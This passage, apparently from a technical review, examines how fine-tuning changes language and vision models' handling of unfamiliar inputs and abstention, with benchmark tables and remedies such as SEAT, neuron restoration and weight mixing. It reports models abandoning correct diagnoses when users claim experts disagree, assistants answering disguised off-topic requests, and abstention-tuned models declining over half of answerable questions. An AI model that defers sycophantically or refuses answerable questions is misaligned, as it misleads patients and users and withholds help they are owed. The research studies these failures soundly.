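The small difference in definitions could be due to chance, since the confidence intervals overlap. The difference in judging jargon is larger and persisted across four rewordings of the prompt.

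UltraMedical was also more confident in its errors. With two possible answers, a logit gap of 3.04 means a confidence of about 95%, compared with 84% for a gap of 1.64. Keng and Sun plot calibration but don't give a summary number. Their plots show that UltraMedical's accuracy fell short of its confidence when its confidence was high, while the general model's accuracy stayed closer to its confidence.

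In 563 of the 565 disagreements, UltraMedical called the term jargon and the general model did not. We would expect this if both models ranked the terms in much the same order but UltraMedical had a lower threshold for "jargon". Keng and Sun's analysis of the models' internal components supports this explanation, because much the same components were useful in both, but UltraMedical relied more heavily on some that favour the answer "jargon". Reducing the influence of those components corrected 270 of UltraMedical's errors on ordinary terms but introduced 146 new errors on jargon.

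Some of UltraMedical's 367 errors may be disagreements about what counts as jargon, though. Every term in the test came from a collection that medical experts had marked as hard for people with at most a seventh-grade education. Keng and Sun reclassified a term as ordinary when an automatic comparison found its medical definition close to an everyday one. UltraMedical called "vaccination" jargon, for example, which was an error under the benchmark's labels but agreed with the experts' original marking.

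Even with perfect labels, the test would provide little evidence of whether the models can recognise inputs from outside medicine, because all the text came from medical records. Keng and Sun say they could not isolate the effect of medical fine-tuning because of UltraMedical's training data and procedure. They tried to train a controlled version of their own, but the results were too unreliable to use. The comparison does show that a medical model can be more confident than its general counterpart without being more accurate, even in its own field.

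### Medical models that give up correct answers

Some medical models also seem unusually ready to abandon a correct answer when a user disagrees, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. In *Benchmarking and Mitigating Sycophancy in Medical Vision Language Models*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models that answer questions about medical images. They asked each model again the questions it had answered correctly, this time adding pressure such as a claim that an expert disagreed, and counted how often the answer changed. On average, medical models changed 70.5% of these answers, general open models 53.3% and commercial models 43.6%.

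Xu and colleagues conclude that medical fine-tuning makes models more sycophantic, but they compared groups of different models rather than the same models before and after fine-tuning. They also built their benchmark from questions on which models had already changed their answers, so the sycophancy rates are far higher than they would be on ordinary questions.

The medical models were less accurate to begin with, which could raise their rates without any extra deference. More of their correct answers may have been lucky guesses, which should be much easier to overturn. On a test of 100 questions with four options each, a model that can reliably answer 40 and guesses the rest will get about 15 more right by luck, so 27% of its correct answers are guesses. A model that can reliably answer 80 will get about 5 more right by luck, or 6% of its correct answers.

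Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *ROUNDS* that low accuracy is not the whole explanation. They asked seven language models to diagnose 1,035 medical cases, then suggested a wrong diagnosis, attributing the same one to either experienced clinicians or medically untrained neighbours. The table shows final accuracy on the largest set, 600 cases from medical examinations.

| Model | Type | After neighbours' advice (%) | After clinicians' advice (%) |
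|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | General | 70.5 | 56.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | General | 52.7 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | General | 42.3 | 36.3 |
| MedGemma-27B | Medical | 60.3 | 25.7 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | Medical | 37.7 | 17.5 |
| Med42-70B | Medical | 55.2 | 17.5 |
| Med42-8B | Medical | 42.2 | 7.7 |

Qwen3-4B, a general model, and Med42-8B, a medical one, were almost equally accurate after advice from neighbours. After advice from clinicians, Qwen3-4B's accuracy was 36.3% and Med42-8B's was 7.7%. The prompts explicitly allowed the models to abstain, but when they abandoned a correct diagnosis, they switched to a wrong one more often than they abstained.

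None of these general models is the base model of any of the medical ones, so the cause could be something other than medical training. If medical training is the cause, perhaps models learn from medical text that clinicians are usually right. This failure differs from accepting an input from outside the model's domain, because the questions were medical and the models had often answered them correctly. It is at most indirect evidence that specialisation can make a model's uncertainty a poorer guide to its behaviour.

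### General models that fail at a narrow job

When a specialist answers questions outside its field, fine-tuning may not be the cause, because general models do the same when a developer confines them to one job with only a prompt. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) gave 20 open models instructions for 21 jobs, such as scheduling medical appointments. Each set of instructions listed what the assistant should and should not do, supplied a standard refusal and gave examples.

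The off-topic requests were 3,351 factual multiple-choice questions on many subjects. Lei and colleagues also had a language model rewrite each question so that it looked relevant to the job but still asked for the same information. The table gives the English-language results for some of the models.

| Model | Valid requests accepted (%) | Plain off-topic requests refused (%) | Disguised off-topic requests refused (%) |
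|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 99.05 | 99.32 | 28.70 |
| Qwen3 8B | 87.52 | 98.96 | 45.95 |
| Mistral 24B | 73.14 | 99.91 | 76.44 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.32 | 80.42 | 35.82 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.62 | 69.73 | 4.21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.52 | 25.47 | 1.62 |

Several models refused almost every plain off-topic request, but every model in the table did much worse on disguised ones. Mistral refused the most, partly because it tended to refuse requests of all kinds, including more than a quarter of valid ones. Larger models did not always do better, as the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 refused more disguised requests than the 235-billion-parameter version. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so their refusal rates are a poor guide to those of current models.

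Lei and colleagues' results are useful here mainly as a baseline. Llama 3.1 8B, from the same family as UltraMedical, accepted about three-quarters of the plain off-topic requests. If UltraMedical, deployed as a medical assistant, answered 75% of questions about history or physics, it would match a general model of the same size with only a prompt, although the figure alone would look like serious damage from fine-tuning. To show that fine-tuning had weakened rejection, the tester would have to give the base model the same instructions and questions.

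The benchmark also measures only the models' responses. A model that answered a plain physics question may still have represented it as irrelevant to appointment scheduling. This is less certain for a disguised question, which the model may have represented as a valid request.

### Specialists in medical use

Most evidence from specialist models in use concerns how they are built. *Classification Performance of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Common Skin Lesions* describes a classifier for emergency departments with only three labels. An image of contact dermatitis, a drug reaction or a deep vein thrombosis would receive one of those three labels. In the validation study, a rule that deferred any image below 80% confidence accepted 94% of the images and caught two of the classifier's four errors. Another error had a recorded confidence of 100%, so no confidence threshold could have caught it.

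All four errors were on conditions the classifier had labels for. The study included no images of other conditions, so it doesn't show how often the rule would have caught one. Krumpl and colleagues found that softmax confidence is often better at flagging a model's mistakes on familiar images than at telling those mistakes apart from unfamiliar images, so success at the first task would not guarantee success at the second.

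Hospitals can also put a separate check in front of a specialist model. *Practical applications of deep learning* reports a network that identifies the type of a radiograph, such as a chest seen from the front or an ankle from the side. Its uses include confirming that an image matches the doctor's order and sending it to the right specialist model. A chest model behind such a check doesn't need to recognise ankle images, because they should never reach it.

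The network's average accuracy was 94.0% on images from outside the original hospital, which is good for sorting but would produce many false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose 5 of 1,000 radiographs show the wrong body part. Used as a check, the network would catch nearly all 5 but misidentify about 60 of the 995 correct ones, so only about 8% of its alarms would be real. Accuracy varied by type and was only 61% for one view of the shoulder. If the input isn't a radiograph, a check that must choose from a fixed list of body parts has the same weakness as the specialist model behind it.

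Both studies show why a hospital needs a way to reject unfamiliar inputs. Neither compares a specialist model with its base model on such inputs, so they don't show whether fine-tuning increased that need.

Rules for companies needn't depend on that comparison, because a user who gets a harmful answer from an appointment assistant is no better off if the general model underneath would have given the same one. Lei and colleagues cite the EU AI Act, the US standards agency NIST and the software-security organisation OWASP as treating operation outside a system's scope as a critical vulnerability.

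### Where accepting a foreign input does most harm

The risk in a particular deployment depends on how often foreign inputs arrive, how many of them the system accepts, what each accepted one costs and whether a person catches it in time. For $N$ inputs, the expected harm is

$$N \times f \times a \times (1 - r) \times c$$

where $f$ is the share of inputs that are foreign, $a$ the share of those that the system accepts, $r$ the share of accepted ones that a reviewer catches, and $c$ the cost of each one that gets through.

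A shop's chatbot might receive 1,000 messages, 100 of them off-topic. If it answers 75 of those and nobody checks, all 75 answers reach customers. A skin classifier might receive 1,000 images, 10 of them showing conditions it has no label for. If it accepts 5 of those and a doctor catches 4, one error remains. If that error is 100 times as harmful as a silly answer from the chatbot, the classifier does more harm overall. The table compares four kinds of deployment in the same way, using rough judgements, not measurements.

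| Deployment | Foreign inputs | Cost of accepting one | Review by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot for one company | Very common | Usually low, but high for medical or legal advice | Rare |
| Automatic inspection in a food factory | Rare | High if the item causes an allergic reaction | None for accepted items |
| Radiograph model that assists a radiologist | Occasional | High | Every image |
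| Skin classifier that decides which patients wait | Common | High | Possibly too late |

The skin classifier that decides who waits carries the most risk of the four, because patients may arrive with any condition and a doctor may see the result only after the delay has harmed the patient. *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?* also describes rare diseases, unusual symptoms and changes in how hospitals take images as routine in medicine. The food factory ranks second because, although foreign material may be rare there, nobody rechecks the items that the system passes.

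Review helps less when the reviewer and the model make the same mistakes. If a doctor suggests a wrong diagnosis and the medical model adopts it, as the models Fang and colleagues tested often did, its agreement looks like a second opinion but adds no evidence. A reviewer who sees only the cases the model was unsure about would also miss the skin image it misclassified with 100% confidence.

Fine-tuning changes $a$. At Chen and colleagues' average rates for RoBERTa with Mahalanobis distance, it would multiply the harm by about 2.7 under background shift and roughly halve it for new classes from the same source. In a factory with one fixed camera, unfamiliar inputs are mostly new objects under familiar lighting, so fine-tuning may help. It is riskier for a hospital network that sends images from many scanners to one specialist model, provided that the system should reject images from an unfamiliar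 scanner.

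## Remedies that change the training or the weights

An engineer can try to limit the damage by training more gently, adding an objective that preserves the base model's behaviour, or moving the fine-tuned weights partway back towards the base model's. In trials, these remedies have recovered some of the lost ability to detect unfamiliar inputs or abstain from answering them, often with a small drop in accuracy on in-distribution (ID) inputs. But the trials used different kinds of unfamiliar input, and a remedy for one kind sometimes worsened detection of another.

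### Stopping early

The simplest remedy is to train for less time. Uppaal and colleagues measured RoBERTa after each of ten epochs and recommend stopping early to balance accuracy against detection. The table shows FPR95 using Mahalanobis distance under ordinary cross-entropy training, with ID accuracy in brackets. The middle column shows their figures if training had stopped at the first epoch whose accuracy is within one point of the best.

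| ID data → OOD data | After 1 epoch (%) | Within one point of best accuracy (%) | After 10 epochs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB → SST-2 | 25.4 (93.8) | Epoch 1: 25.4 (93.8) | 61.8 (93.9) |
| 20 Newsgroups → RTE | 22.1 (79.1) | Epoch 4: 23.8 (85.1) | 28.5 (85.8) |
| NewsCategory → unseen classes | 62.6 (74.5) | Epoch 7: 47.5 (88.4) | 47.9 (89.0) |

On IMDB, stopping after the first epoch is clearly better, because the last nine added only 0.1 points of accuracy and more than doubled the share of foreign reviews the model accepted. On 20 Newsgroups, FPR95 rose from 0.0% in the base model, and most of that rise had already happened by the end of the first epoch. On NewsCategory, where fine-tuning helps, stopping after one epoch would have made both accuracy and detection worse than training to the end.

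The rule avoids that mistake without needing any examples of unfamiliar text. But it was fitted after the fact to three single runs, so it needs testing on others. An epoch on IMDB also took 6,250 weight updates, and a model saved partway through the first epoch might have kept more of its ability to detect SST-2.

Training only the head would leave the distance scores unchanged, but it can give much lower accuracy than full fine-tuning. On 20 Newsgroups, Uppaal and colleagues got about 61% accuracy after 100 epochs of head-only training, compared with 86% after ten epochs of full fine-tuning.

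### Holding the features in place

Chen and colleagues tried three ways of protecting RoBERTa's pretrained features while still training every weight:

- RecAdam, an optimiser that pulls the weights towards their pretrained values and gradually relaxes the pull.
- A learning rate ten times higher for the head than for the rest of the network, so that the head adapts before the features have moved far.
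- Linear probing followed by full fine-tuning, the remedy that Kumar and colleagues proposed.

They also tested two contrastive losses from earlier work on text classifiers. The more successful one adds a margin. For texts $i$, $p$ and $n$ in a training batch, where $p$ has the same label as $i$ and $n$ has a different one, it penalises

$$\lVert h_i - h_p \rVert^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \max\big(0,\; \xi - \lVert h_i - h_n \rVert^2\big)$$

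averaged over the batch. The margin $\xi$ is the largest squared distance between any two texts with the same label. If $\xi$ is 10, two texts with different labels incur a penalty of 3 at a squared distance of 7 and none at 12. The loss therefore stops pushing classes apart once they are far enough from each other.

The table gives the average FPR95 with Mahalanobis distance over the same four background-shift and four semantic-shift pairs as before.

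| Training | Background shift (%) | Semantic shift (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (frozen features) | 29.90 | 70.68 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 80.95 | 33.89 |
| RecAdam | 78.39 | 33.13 |
| Faster-learning head | 76.18 | 31.63 |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 60.26 | 41.59 |
| Contrastive loss without a margin | 82.57 | 38.15 |
| Contrastive loss with a margin | 51.68 | 37.57 |

RecAdam and the faster head helped slightly with both kinds of shift. Linear probing followed by fine-tuning recovered about 40% of what fine-tuning had lost under background shift, but gave up about a fifth of what fine-tuning had gained under semantic shift. We would expect this if the method only keeps the features closer to where they started. Chen and colleagues don't give the ID accuracy of these three methods, so we don't know whether the methods lower it.

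The margin loss did better than linear probing followed by fine-tuning on both kinds of shift, and it changed ID performance very little. The largest fall on any of the eight datasets was 0.35 points, on IMDB. But its benefits were uneven. When the SST-2 classifier received IMDB reviews, FPR95 fell from 91.28% to 32.61%, but the Jigsaw classifier stayed at chance when it received tweets. On text from other tasks, the loss lowered the SST-2 classifier's average FPR95 from 48.82% to 29.43% and slightly raised the 20 Newsgroups classifier's, from 15.75% to 18.51%.

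### Freezing part of an object detector

Another common precaution is to freeze some layers and train the rest, so that the network keeps more of what it learned earlier. Bui and colleagues found that whether this works depends on the architecture. They fine-tuned four object detectors to different depths and measured how much coverage each lost on everyday objects outside its new vocabulary.

As expected, OWLv2 lost more coverage when more of it was trained. At IoU 0.7, it lost 0.70 points when only its heads were trained and 52.24 when everything was. YOLOX also lost more coverage with each additional group of layers trained. On the tabletop images, however, RF-DETR lost 10.43 points when trained to an intermediate depth and 5.12 when everything was trained. On car parts, Faster R-CNN lost 36.98 points when its main image-processing layers were frozen and the part that proposes regions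 was trained, more than the 30.08 it lost when everything was trainable.

One possible reason is that training distorts the proposal part more when the features beneath it are frozen. Bui and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it resembles Mai and colleagues' finding that freezing the head of an image classifier made its features worse.

No fine-tuning depth is safe for every detector, so Bui and colleagues recommend measuring coverage at several. Each depth took about half an hour to train on one graphics card in their experiments. An engineer would discard any version that performs badly on the new domain, then any that another version beats on both accuracy and coverage, and choose among the rest. For OWLv2, this leaves one version with very little training. For RF-DETR, it leaves several, including the fully fine-tuned one.

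### Training on swapped names

SEAT, the method that Shen and colleagues propose for language models, combines partial freezing with a penalty for answering questions about things the model was never taught. It has four steps:

1. Choose 20% of the weights at random to train and freeze the other 80%.
2. Copy each training example and replace its subject with a randomly generated name.
3. Compare the original model's predictions on the copy with those of the model in training.
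4. Penalise the difference while teaching the model the original fact.

The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{FT}} + \gamma\; \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}} \Big[ \sum_y p_{\text{base}}(y \mid \tilde{x}) \log \frac{p_{\text{base}}(y \mid \tilde{x})}{p_\theta(y \mid \tilde{x})} \Big]$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FT}}$ is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, $\tilde{x}$ is an example with a swapped name, and $\gamma$ is 1. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models make identical predictions.

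Suppose the training data contain the address of Wnzatj SAS, an invented company. In the swapped copy, the question is about the address of another invented company, and the original model would abstain with a probability of 90%. If the model in training abstains with a probability of only 10%, the penalty is about 1.76. At 80%, it is about 0.04. (The real calculation compares probabilities for each next token, not for whole responses.) The model can therefore learn the address of Wnzatj SAS without penalty, but it is penalised for learning a general habit of supplying addresses.

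Shen and colleagues tested SEAT on the three training sets (contracts, authors and news) that had eliminated abstention in ordinary fine-tuning. The table shows how often the models properly abstained on the 187 questions about invented things. Each range covers all three training sets.

| Method | Llama3-8B (%) | Qwen2.5-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Penalty on changing weights important for abstention | 0.0–6.8 | 3.7–14.7 |
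| LoRA with a penalty on changing the outputs | 0.0–16.2 | 20.9–26.7 |
| R-Tuning | 0.0–2.1 | 5.2–18.9 |
| Replay | 48.7–80.6 | 63.9–78.0 |
| SEAT | 95.4–97.7 | 99.4–100.0 |

SEAT also learned the new facts, with a word-overlap score of at least 0.987 out of 1. It correctly answered 99.1% of a set of well-known questions, such as who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*, so it wasn't abstaining on everything. But those questions are very easy, and a model could answer them all and still abstain too often on facts it has learned less well.

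Replay, described earlier, mixed in one abstention example for every new fact, drawn from real and invented questions the original model couldn't answer. SEAT doesn't need such a collection, because the original model's predictions serve as the targets for the swapped names. However, it can only preserve what that model already does. If the original model makes up an address for an unknown company, the penalty will train the specialist to do the same.

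#### Which part of SEAT does the work

For Llama fine-tuned on the contracts, Shen and colleagues tested each half of the method separately.

| Method | Abstention (%) |
|---|---|
| Swapped-name penalty, all weights trained | 63.0 |
| 80% of weights frozen, no penalty | 80.6 |
| Both | 95.4 |

Freezing alone therefore did more than the penalty alone on these questions, but it may have done less on questions that closely resemble the training data. When asked for the delivery address in an unseen contract, the model with only frozen weights made up an address in Brussels, while the SEAT model abstained.

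Without the penalty, choosing more carefully which weights to freeze raised abstention to as much as 90.5%. That figure is probably too high, because the method used the test questions to estimate each weight's importance for abstention. With the penalty, abstention was about 95% whether the weights were chosen carefully or at random.

Shen and colleagues offer a proof that freezing weights limits how far the activations can move. Each training step changes the weights by the learning rate times the gradient, and freezing weights sets part of the gradient to zero, which can only shorten it. But the comparison assumes equal learning rates, and the sparse runs used higher ones. If the gradient is spread evenly over the weights, keeping 20% of them shortens it to $\sqrt{0.2} \approx 0.45$ of its full length. Llama's learning rate was twice that of full fine-tuning, which gives a step 0.89 times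 as long. Qwen's was three times as high, which gives a step 1.34 times as long, so the proof can't explain why Qwen kept its abstention. The measurements are better evidence. In Llama, activations for unseen questions moved less as more weights were frozen, and abstention was highest with 80% frozen.

SEAT swaps in random names, and many names in the main test are also random, which could have made that test easier. Models trained with SEAT on contracts and tested on authors, or the reverse, also did well, abstaining on 91% to 96% of questions. The wording of those questions doesn't reveal that their subjects are imaginary. But all of these tests use subjects unfamiliar to the model, and none measures whether a model fine-tuned on medicine would recognise an ordinary question as outside medicine.

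### Teaching a model to say "I don't know"

Refusal-aware tuning adds abstention to the training data. The developer first tests which questions the model can answer, then keeps the answers to those questions and attaches an expression of ignorance to the others. In the original version, *R-Tuning*, the expression follows the answer. This may partly explain R-Tuning's poor results in the trial of SEAT, where a made-up answer followed by an expression of doubt wouldn't have counted as abstention.

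Shi and colleagues applied to their HotpotQA specialist a version that teaches the model to answer "I don't know". The specialist then refused many more questions of every kind but became little better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones, and its accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 30.65% to 27.05%. Mixing a small number of "I don't know" examples into the original fine-tuning reduced accuracy less, to 29.15%, but the resulting model hardly distinguished between the two kinds of question. If the test of false premises had equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, that model refused about 99% of the unanswerable ones and 97% of the answerable ones.

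#### More abstention without better judgement

*DeclineCraft* shows the same problem in models that other developers had fine-tuned to abstain. The benchmark contains questions about the video game Minecraft and passages from a wiki as it stood in March 2025. Its 300 unanswerable questions concern features added to the wiki later, such as copper horse armour, and its 700 answerable ones concern older features.

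As described earlier, Trust-Align 3B correctly abstained far more often than the original model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, but attempted fewer than half of the answerable questions. A stricter threshold alone can produce this pattern. Suppose the original model attempted 93% of the answerable questions. The sensitivity, $d'$, would then be about the same before and after:

| Model | Answerable attempted (%) | Unanswerable not correctly declined (%) | $d'$ |
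|---|---|---|---|
| Original (first figure assumed) | 93 | 64.3 | 1.1 |
| Trust-Align 3B | 43.6 | 10.7 | 1.1 |

On this assumption, fine-tuning made the model much more cautious but no better at recognising which questions it could answer. A developer could have got the same result by making the original model answer only when it was more confident, if its confidence was available as a score.

*DeclineCraft* supports this reading. It compares three abstention-tuned models (Trust-Align 3B, its 7-billion-parameter version and one other) with 40 other combinations of model and reasoning setting. The highest rate of correct abstention among those 40, at each rate of attempting answerable questions, forms a frontier. The three fine-tuned models fell on or near this frontier, not beyond it, and also gave fewer correct answers. This evidence is slightly indirect because the frontier comes from other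 models. The best test would vary each original model's threshold and check whether the resulting curve passes through the fine-tuned result.

A clinic may still prefer a model that attempts fewer questions if a wrong answer about a drug dose does far more harm than an unnecessary "I don't know". Training a model to abstain also doesn't always make it withhold so many correct answers. When Arora, Liu and colleagues rewarded abstention on mathematics problems, most of the answers their model learned to withhold were wrong.

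### Restoring selected neurons

Shi and colleagues tried to repair specialist models without retraining them, because their probes suggested that these models still distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions. Their method restores some of a model's neurons (rows of a weight matrix) to their values before fine-tuning.

1. Estimate how important each neuron is for abstention and for the specialist's task. The estimate is the average squared gradient of the loss with respect to the neuron's weights, using 128 examples of each kind.
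2. Rank the neurons in each layer by

$$r = s_{\text{hon}} \log \frac{s_{\text{hon}}}{s_{\text{task}}}$$

where $s_{\text{hon}}$ is the importance for abstention and $s_{\text{task}}$ the importance for the task. Select the top half. A neuron with importances of 4 and 1 scores about 5.5, while one with 4 and 4 scores zero because the task needs it equally.

3. Find the 40% of layers in which fine-tuning changed the selected neurons most. Together with the previous step, this selects 20% of the weights.
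4. Return those weights to their earlier values and leave the other 80% as fine-tuning left them.
5. Adjust the restored weights so that each layer's outputs on the abstention examples stay close to those of the original model. This compensates for the 80% that still differ. The size of each adjustment comes from a formula based on the second derivatives of the difference in outputs.

The repair took about four minutes, compared with nine for refusal-aware tuning, and accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 30.65% to 30.30%. Shi and colleagues report recovering 33.25% of the lost honesty, but that figure is hard to interpret because their main results leave out the original model.

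Sensitivity is a clearer measure, so the table estimates it from the published scores, again assuming equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. The table also includes preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse responses.

| Measure | Specialist | Refusal-aware tuning | Preference training | Neuron restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $d'$, false premises | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
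| $d'$, invented concepts | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| $d'$, altered ordinary questions | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| HotpotQA accuracy (%) | 30.65 | 27.05 | 29.00 | 30.30 |

Neuron restoration noticeably improved discrimination only for invented concepts, and preference training did about as well. Restoration's main advantage is that it reduces accuracy less. Much of its effect on refusals again comes from a lower threshold for refusing. On false premises, the repaired specialist's refusal rate rose from 50% to about 89% on unanswerable questions, but also from 26% to 71% on answerable ones.

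The ablations also cast doubt on how much of the benefit comes from the restored neurons themselves. Averaged over five tests, the specialist refused unanswerable questions 31.1 percentage points more often than answerable ones. Restoring the selected neurons raised this gap to only 33.1 points. Most of the improvement appeared after the final adjustment, which is fitted to examples of abstention and raised the gap to 42.6. The selection still matters, because the gap was 36.3 when Shi and colleagues kept the adjustment but chose the neurons at random.

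### Mixing the old weights back in

Bui and colleagues found an even simpler repair for object detectors. They took a weighted average of the pretrained weights, $\theta_{\text{pre}}$, and the fine-tuned weights, $\theta_{\text{ft}}$:

$$\theta_\alpha = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{pre}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{ft}}$$

With $\alpha = 0.25$, a weight that fine-tuning moved from 1 to 2 becomes 1.75. The same formula would give $W_0 + 0.75BA$ for a LoRA specialist, but this trial tested only detectors. A new classification head has no pretrained counterpart, so it keeps its fine-tuned weights.

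Earlier research suggests that fine-tuned models usually stay in the same low-loss region as the pretrained model they came from, so averages of the two models' weights tend to work too.

A mixture with $\alpha = 0.25$ increased coverage for all three detectors tested, on both tabletop images and car parts. It lowered ID average precision by less than one point in four of the six cases and by 2.47 points in the worst. Precision fell sharply when the mixture contained much more of the pretrained state. On the tabletop images, YOLOX's average precision was 79.98 with a quarter of the pretrained state, 66.61 with half and 24.18 with three-quarters.

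An engineer can choose $\alpha$ without examples of unfamiliar objects by deciding how much ID accuracy to give up. Bui and colleagues allowed an average loss of one point and chose $\alpha$ using five of six cases, leaving out a different case each time. The chosen values were between 0.25 and 0.27, and coverage always improved in the case left out. Allowing a loss of a quarter of a point gave an $\alpha$ of about 0.15, and allowing five points gave about 0.36.

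#### Why the normalisation statistics matter

Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale each internal value $x$ using a stored mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Training updates $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ as running averages over the images it processes, not by gradient descent. After fine-tuning on tabletop photographs, these statistics describe those photographs. If a value averages 5 in tabletop photographs and 8 in everyday scenes, the fine-tuned network subtracts 5 from both, so everyday scenes reach the next layer shifted by 3.

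Bui and colleagues mixed these statistics along with the weights. In YOLOX, mixing the weights alone recovered 6.28 points of coverage on car parts and 2.74 on tabletop images at IoU 0.5. The statistics accounted for about 35% of the total recovery on car parts and about 55% on tabletop images, so the full mixture recovered roughly 10 of the 18 points lost on car parts and 6 of the 10 lost on tabletop images.

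A standard way to adapt a network to a new domain is to recalculate its normalisation statistics on images from that domain. In YOLOX, this gave the same ID accuracy, within the margin of error, as mixing them with the pretrained ones, but 2.24 to 3.48 points less coverage. Fully restoring the pretrained statistics recovered most of the coverage but lowered average precision by 14.5 points. This part of the repair would not apply to RoBERTa or Llama, which normalise each input by its own values and store no such statistics.

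Mixing the weights is not always the best choice. On Faster R-CNN, penalising movement away from the pretrained weights during training gave better coverage than mixing at the same ID accuracy in 22 of 24 comparisons. On YOLOX, the same penalty gave worse coverage in all 24. Developers who still have some of the pretraining images can do better by replaying them during fine-tuning and then mixing the weights.

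### Results by type of unfamiliar input

The table shows the main results, giving the figure for ordinary fine-tuning first, then the figure for the same model with the remedy. For remedies applied after fine-tuning, the first figure is for the fine-tuned model before the remedy. FPR95, abstention and coverage measure different things, so figures from different trials don't show which remedy is best.

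| Remedy | Unfamiliar input | Without → with remedy | Cost on ID inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping (Uppaal and colleagues) | Film reviews from another source | FPR95 61.8% → 25.4% | 0.1 points of accuracy |
| Early stopping (Uppaal and colleagues) | New classes of news | FPR95 47.9% → 47.5% | 0.6 points of accuracy |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning (Chen and colleagues) | Background shift | FPR95 80.95% → 60.26% | Not reported |
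| Linear probing, then fine-tuning (Chen and colleagues) | Semantic shift | FPR95 33.89% → 41.59% | Not reported |
| Margin loss (Chen and colleagues) | Background shift | FPR95 80.95% → 51.68% | At most 0.35 points |
| Margin loss (Chen and colleagues) | Semantic shift | FPR95 33.89% → 37.57% | At most 0.35 points |
| Freezing layers (Bui and colleagues) | Everyday objects outside the new vocabulary | Better or worse coverage, depending on the detector | Varies with depth |
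| Replay (Shen and colleagues) | Questions about invented things | Abstention 0% → 49–81% | At most 1 point of recall of the new facts |
| SEAT (Shen and colleagues) | Questions about invented things | Abstention 0% → 95–100% | At most 1.3 points of recall of the new facts |
| Refusal-aware tuning (Shi and colleagues) | Questions with false premises | $d'$ 0.6 → 0.7 | 3.6 points of accuracy |
| Abstention tuning, Trust-Align 3B (*DeclineCraft*) | Questions about later additions to a game | Correct abstention 35.7% → 89.3% | Attempts only 43.6% of answerable questions |
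| Neuron restoration (Shi and colleagues) | Questions with false premises | $d'$ 0.6 → 0.7 | 0.35 points of accuracy |
| Mixing in a quarter of the pretrained state (Bui and colleagues) | Everyday objects outside the new vocabulary | About 6 of 10 and 10 of 18 lost points of coverage recovered (YOLOX) | At most 2.47 points of average precision |

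## Remedies that leave the weights unchanged

Engineers can also leave the fine-tuned model unchanged and instead adjust its outputs, check its inputs or add to its prompt. Several of these remedies use the base model, which still has any information that fine-tuning removed. The fine-tuned model stays as accurate as before on the inputs it labels, but the system may reject valid inputs and often has to run a second model.

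### Raising the logits of absent classes

To correct image classifiers that rarely named classes absent from the fine-tuning data, Mai and colleagues added a constant $\gamma$ to the logit of every absent class. Choosing $\gamma$ is difficult because the engineer has no images of those classes. They tried two methods:

- The average logit gap uses the fine-tuning images. For each image, it takes the average logit of the wrong tuned classes and subtracts the average logit of the absent classes. The average difference over all the images is $\gamma$. In the base model the two averages are about equal, so the gap estimates the bias that fine-tuning added.
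- Pseudo cross-validation hides some of the tuned classes, fine-tunes a fresh copy of the base model on the rest, and finds the $\gamma$ that balances accuracy on the two groups. It does this three times with different splits.

For example, suppose a photograph of a dent produces logits of 5 for scratch and 3 for crack, but 1 for glove and −1 for mug. The averages are 4 and 0, so this photograph contributes a gap of 4.

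The table shows accuracy on tuned classes, then on absent ones.

| Model | Drawings (%) | VTAB (%) | Office-Home (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 23.5 / 23.8 | 59.3 / 57.4 | 61.8 / 65.5 |
| Fine-tuned | 81.3 / 3.5 | 86.4 / 39.1 | 88.3 / 22.4 |
| With average logit gap | 80.3 / 30.5 | 85.3 / 48.2 | 87.7 / 44.9 |
| With pseudo cross-validation | 60.1 / 54.0 | 47.1 / 67.8 | 82.3 / 63.1 |

Correcting by the average logit gap lowered accuracy on the tuned classes by about one point or less. It recovered roughly half of the loss on VTAB and Office-Home, and on the drawings it recovered more than had been lost. Pseudo cross-validation recovered more, but on VTAB it overcorrected so much that accuracy over all classes fell from 62.8% without correction to 57.4%.

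Fine-tuning also makes the head's weights larger for tuned classes than for absent ones. Rescaling them to equal length to correct this hardly helped on the drawings, where absent-class accuracy rose from 3.5% to 3.8%.

The correction can't work on the factory's specialist model because its new head has no logits for absent classes. The factory could instead keep the old labels during fine-tuning and reject any photograph the model assigns to one of them, but Mai and colleagues did not test their correction as a detector of unfamiliar inputs. This method would also miss objects that the base model never had a label for.

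The correction also cannot restore an object that a detector has stopped marking, as Bui and colleagues point out. A constant added to only some classes could change a ranking of boxes based on class logits. But three of their four main detectors ranked boxes by a score that ignores class, and the fourth kept all its boxes, so the constant would not have changed which boxes they kept. The correction cannot move a box that has shifted off its object either.

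### Checking inputs with the base model

Another approach is to let the base model decide which inputs the specialist sees:

1. Run a set of ID examples through the base model and record their features.
2. Fit a score to those features, such as a Mahalanobis distance from their average.
3. Set the threshold so that 95% of a separate set of ID examples pass.
4. Score each new input in the same way and send it to the specialist only if it passes.

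Fine-tuning can't damage a check that uses the base model's features, because those features never change. For the RoBERTa classifier of short film reviews, such a check would have caught almost all the long reviews that a check using the fine-tuned model's features missed.

#### ReSCOPED

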